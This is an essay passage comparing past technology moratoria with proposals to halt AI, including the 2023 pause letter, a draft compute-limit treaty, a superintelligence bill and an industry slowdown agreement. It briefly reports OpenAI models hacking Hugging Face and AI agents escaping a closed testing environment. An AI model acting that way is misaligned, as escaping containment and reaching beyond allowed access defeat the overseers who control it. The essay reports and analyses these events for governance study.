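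Before AI Impacts began its case studies of resisted technologies, its founder, Katja Grace, wrote a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the Asilomar meeting as a possible precedent for acting early on risks from AI. The comparison is weakest on timing. Berg and his colleagues were worried about experiments that laboratories would run within months, whereas in 2015 most people who worried about advanced AI thought it was decades away. That gap has since narrowed a great deal. Almost nobody had invested in gene splicing by 1974, and the contrast with investment in AI has grown since 2015.

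All these surveys can mislead because of how their cases were chosen. A collection of technologies that people resisted can show that resistance happens, but not how often, since it leaves out the technologies that people considered resisting and then built. The forgotten projects that Maas worries about would bias the surveys in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which error is larger. Crootof, Watts, and Scharre and Lamberth guard against the problem by including failures, but they have few cases. Crootof drew eight traits from nine examples, so some of the traits may fit by chance. Blinding lasers were one of the nine, so the laser ban would be expected to match her list well.

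Hindsight also affects judgments of the most important factor, a weapon's value. Armies stop improving a weapon once states have banned it, so the low value that a scholar uses to explain the ban may partly be a result of it.

Nuclear weapons are one of the few subjects for which someone has counted both the abandoned projects and the completed ones. Maas puts the number of national programmes started or considered at between 31 and 38. Nine countries have the weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different country, between 22 and 29 of them, or roughly three in four, ended without a lasting arsenal. That much restraint has probably made the world safer, because the danger of nuclear war grows with the number of countries that could start one, but it did not prevent the bomb's invention. A similar record would be encouraging for a kind of AI whose danger came mainly from its spread,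 but it would not be enough if a single developer could cause a disaster.

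## The case for and against stopping AI research in the same way, 2023–2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. As precedent, the letter said that "society has hit pause on other technologies" with potentially catastrophic effects, and added, "We can do so here." A footnote gave the examples of human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics.

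### The letter's argument and what followed

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 could do catastrophic harm, and nobody can reliably control them.
2. Society has paused other technologies that might have done catastrophic harm.
3. AI is like those technologies in whatever made a pause possible.
4. So society can pause AI as well.

The signatories argued for the first premise and asserted the second. They left the third unstated, and it is the one that needs testing.

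The four examples support the second premise unevenly. The American halt to gain-of-function funding was a real pause that later ended. Cloning and germline modification are harder to interpret, because for most of the period nobody could have done either safely. Eugenics hardly fits, because it was an established policy that people abandoned rather than a technology they paused. Several governments sterilised people by force for decades before the practice fell into disgrace. Its abandonment is somewhat encouraging, but it does little to show whether people can stop something before it arrives.

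Nine days later the institute offered doubters a fifth precedent, the Asilomar conference. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) credited the conference with leading to huge progress in biotechnology. The biologists' moratorium lasted seven months and the letter asked for at least six, and in both cases the work was meant to resume under better rules. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for the pause the letter requested, but a poor one for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

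No leading laboratory adopted the pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk signed the letter and started an AI company the same year. He has since indicated that he joined the race because others would build superintelligence without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute's staff had written in 2023 that the companies would probably like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep going.

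In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the 2023 letter's call for a moratorium.

### The rewards for going on

AI companies can sell every model they build on the way to superintelligence and spend the proceeds on the next one, whereas a half-built blinding laser or a cloned embryo that stops dividing after three days is worth nothing. In late 2025 Anthropic announced an expansion onto a million of Google's AI chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. That is hundreds of times the $30 million behind Preventive, the best-funded embryo-editing company. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead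 of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September 2026 both companies were preparing stock market listings that might break records.

Supporters of a halt can answer that today's revenue comes from existing models, which would stay on sale during a halt. The 2023 signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" of enjoying what developers had already built. If every company stopped at once, none would lose customers to a rival with a better model. Companies already hold back some capabilities. OpenAI, for example, planned to limit the most powerful cybersecurity features of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. But people who buy shares at record prices are paying for growth, and a company that promised to stop improving its product would presumably be worth much less.

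Military value separates AI from blinding lasers even more clearly. In 1995 a Pentagon official could find no military requirement for the lasers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a fear that a country with far better AI than its rivals could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way in any dispute indefinitely. They doubt that this is possible, because the country would first have to make itself nearly safe from retaliation. But a rival government might believe in the danger anyway and attack to prevent it.

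That fear could also favour a halt, as Britain's fear of aircraft did in 1907. An army has no use for a system it can't control, and the Future of Life Institute made this point in 2023 when it wrote that nobody "wins" by launching one. The point is sound, but it will persuade only governments that expect to lose control. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a halt, judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one.

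Substitutes made restraint easier in the older cases. Soldiers had dazzlers, and couples had IVF and embryo screening. For AI, the nearest equivalents are today's models and systems built for one job, such as driving a car. These may well satisfy a hospital that wants help with X-rays, but they can't replace a machine that could do almost any job a person can. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the economic arguments, concludes that such machines could plausibly make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is roughly an even chance of widespread automation followed by this kind of growth by the end of the century. No substitute offers comparable growth, so anyone who believes the forecast will find a halt very expensive.

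### The means of stopping it

Few organisations can train the most advanced models at any one time, so in this respect AI looks more like primate cloning than like ordinary software, but others keep joining them. The Future of Life Institute called the group affected by its letter "a very small pool of actors", and argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. That argument now looks weaker. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

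The strongest reason to think AI could be controlled is that it depends on advanced chips, and none of the older cases had a comparable bottleneck. A laser needs no rare component, and an embryologist can buy the materials for CRISPR cheaply. The most advanced chips depend on machines made by a single Dutch company, ASML, for about $200 million each. ASML had built only about 150 of them by late 2022, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. In 2019, factories in Taiwan made 92% of the most advanced chips.

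Developers need fewer chips each year to get the same result, so a government could control the chips for some years but would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates, from work on image recognition, that better methods halve the computing needed every 9 to 16 months. They also point out that a human brain learns everything it knows on very little energy, so nothing in nature prevents the resources needed from falling much further.

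Outsiders can detect a large training run more easily than most breaches of the older rules. He Jiankui edited embryos in secret, and a journalist found out only after the birth. A developer of advanced AI needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors, spies or whistleblowers may notice. They are much less likely to notice a new method that a few people work out in an office. Even developers can miss what their own systems are doing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

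The AI profession has little power to stop developers. Biologists depend on universities and funders that can shut them out, and doctors need a licence. AI researchers need no licence, and their employers supply the chips and salaries, so developers can carry on even if professors object. More than 1,500 professors had signed the 2023 letter by the end of March that year, with no visible effect on the companies' plans.

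The researchers have some power because they are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to the most advanced work. If many of them refused to continue, their employers would struggle to replace them. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories asked for a slowdown. They asked governments to support a global one, rather than asking one another as the biologists of 1974 had, and cited "intense competitive pressure" as a reason against slowing alone.

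### A superintelligence clause on the laser pattern

Negotiators also need a line that everybody can recognise. The laser protocol draws its line by purpose, since it forbids only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. A clause for superintelligence on the same pattern might read:

> States shall not use an AI system specifically designed, as its only function or as one of its functions, to far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. States shall not transfer such a system to anyone.

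This rule would prohibit a government from running a system that its builders had openly called superintelligence. Many AI laboratories have announced that they want to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks, and a prosecutor could use those announcements as evidence, much as one could have used Norinco's sales leaflet. The companies could respond by rewriting them.

Like Protocol IV, the clause covers use and transfer but leaves a state free to build and store the system. This matters more for AI than for lasers, because a stored laser blinds nobody, but a developer has to run a model to test it, and the model may do harm during the test. Adding the words "or train" would close this gap. Since the clause binds only states, governments would also have to promise to stop private companies from doing what it prohibits.

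The phrase "specifically designed" is a deeper problem, because nobody chooses an AI model's abilities the way an engineer chooses a laser's power and wavelength. Scher and colleagues explain that training automatically adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and that the model's behaviour emerges from this process. If a company trained a much larger version of its office assistant and the result outperformed people at nearly everything, the company could claim that it had designed an assistant and that the other abilities were incidental. An exemption for incidental effects, like Article 3 of the laser protocol, would then protect it.

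Lawmakers can avoid this by defining the system by what it can do, so that a company can't escape the ban by pleading good intentions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did this in their bill to ban superintelligence. According to a summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

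But the first definition would cover systems far short of superintelligence, including one that merely matched people at many tasks. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that equals people at all kinds of tasks. If he is right, the bill may cover Astra.

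A test of ability also comes late, because nobody can measure what a system can do until it has been trained. This is presumably why the bill would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues draw the line by quantity instead. Their draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, a number that inspectors can estimate from the chips and the time. It sets two thresholds:

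- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, training is forbidden.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the work.

The treaty would let anyone train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without asking permission. Its upper limit is low enough to forbid training another model at even half the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit there because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

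Under the second part of the treaty, member states would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and put every large group of them under inspection. The largest group an owner could keep outside this system would be equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Erdil and Besiroglu put the speed of one H100 at about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and assume that it does useful work 40% of the time. On those figures, 16 chips would average about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an owner could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations without inspection, but it would take roughly fifteen months.

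The third part restricts research, because otherwise the limits on training would stop working within about five years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100 in a little over four years, and an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²². A training run of that size would not need approval, and the 16 unmonitored chips could finish it in under five days.

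A few examples show how differently the laser-style clause and the treaty would work.

| Activity | Clause on the laser pattern | 2025 draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a general office assistant with 10²⁵ operations | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A state trains a superintelligence with 10²⁶ operations and stores it | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A researcher finds a way to train general models with a tenth of the computing | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
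| A company keeps selling a model it trained before the halt | Allowed, unless it designed the model as a superintelligence | Allowed, on monitored chips |

The treaty would cover much more than the clause, including many harmless things, and it bears little resemblance to the laser protocol. The treaty's drafters want inspectors with physical access to chips, interviews with researchers, and a halt that might last decades. A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty. Members could impose sanctions on a country that refused to comply and, if those failed, take other action to disrupt its work.

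The drafters admit that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. They also accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and hope to leave fields outside AI unrestricted. They argue that every milder plan leaves too high a chance of human extinction, and they regard even 10% as unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller will see no reason to accept these drawbacks, and the history of laser weapons and cloning can't settle that disagreement.

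In May 2025, two of the same researchers made a less demanding proposal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggested that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and technical controls they would need if they later decided on a halt. A government could support this without having decided whether to stop, but it would still have to find and monitor the chips, which is much of the work a halt would require.

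### Two forecasts that use the precedents

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions, such as cheap robots and enough chips, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true. One condition was that human regulation would not derail progress. They gave this a 70% chance, and so a 30% chance that regulation would derail it.

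Their reason was that people "do not invent every technology we could invent". They cited human cloning since the 1990s, germline editing since about 2017, biological weapons and nuclear power. But they called the 30% a guess and did not calculate it from these cases. They also expected the pressure for regulation to grow as people saw machines that could think and talk threaten their jobs.

The figure is the chance of a delay past 2043, not of a permanent halt, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that even a fairly short delay could be enough. Their final estimate does not depend much on this figure, since it would have risen only from 0.4% to about 0.6% if they had been certain that regulation would not interfere.

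Erdil and Besiroglu considered it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent the explosive growth they describe. They observe that history offers few cases of regulating a technology that could raise output tenfold, because people have developed few such technologies, if any. With so few cases, the historical record is weak evidence that regulation would fail, though people sometimes cite it for that. Their pessimism rests more on the arguments that governments would want the wealth and military power, and that falling costs would make a rule harder to enforce every year.

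The closest precedent they found is from the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of certain machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, workers and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Because England was trying to keep for itself machines that other countries wanted, the precedent is discouraging for a country that hopes to keep AI from its rivals but less relevant to countries that agree to go without it.

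The two forecasts can both be right. A ten-year halt that began in 2035 would keep AI from taking over most work by 2043, and explosive growth could still follow in the 2050s. Erdil and Besiroglu also thought large and visible failures of AI systems might frighten people into acting. Some failures of that kind in 2026 revived calls for curbs on the technology.

### Who has tried to call a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a second, shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely. Those conditions make it a moratorium rather than a ban. More than 50,000 people soon signed, among them five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world, according to the Center for AI Safety. The total has since passed 134,000. A poll released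 with the statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the signatories had not explained how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that agreement on a goal can prompt people to work out the details, and the draft treaty, which appeared a few weeks later, contained dozens of pages of details. But the signatories could only ask for a halt, because most of them, unlike Berg and his colleagues in 1974, had no work of their own to stop.

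Congress could ban superintelligence by law, and Sanders announced a bill to do so on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill, which he is sponsoring with Casar, would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had written safety rules. Penalties would be up to 20 years in prison for individuals and dissolution for companies. The bill has not become law. Because it could not bind a laboratory in Shenzhen, it would also make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries.

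Company leaders came closer to an agreement of their own that month. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued all four companies, claiming that an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly cheated customers and broke antitrust law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

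Filing a lawsuit does not settle what the law allows, and these plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for rules. But the suit points to a difficulty that the biologists of 1974 did not face, because they were not selling competing products. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety discussions. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, and President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

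A company can still stop on its own, at least briefly. In late September OpenAI announced that it was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped from a closed testing environment, according to a headline that appeared alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But that pause was a response to an accident, and a company that stopped for years while its rivals continued would soon become irrelevant.

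The American government may have obtained a narrower halt without passing a law. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote that any further work was to go to a small team in close contact with the agency. The companies had found that their unreleased models could make unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency has since disputed these accounts.

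In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

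If the reports are accurate, an intelligence agency could intervene in the laboratories' work faster than Congress could, and without a public debate. VandeHei compares the agency's wider role to a "secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. But the reported request was to move the cryptography research into fewer hands, where the NSA could follow it. That is closer to England's policy on spinning machines than to the Pentagon's 1995 decision to stop developing blinding lasers.
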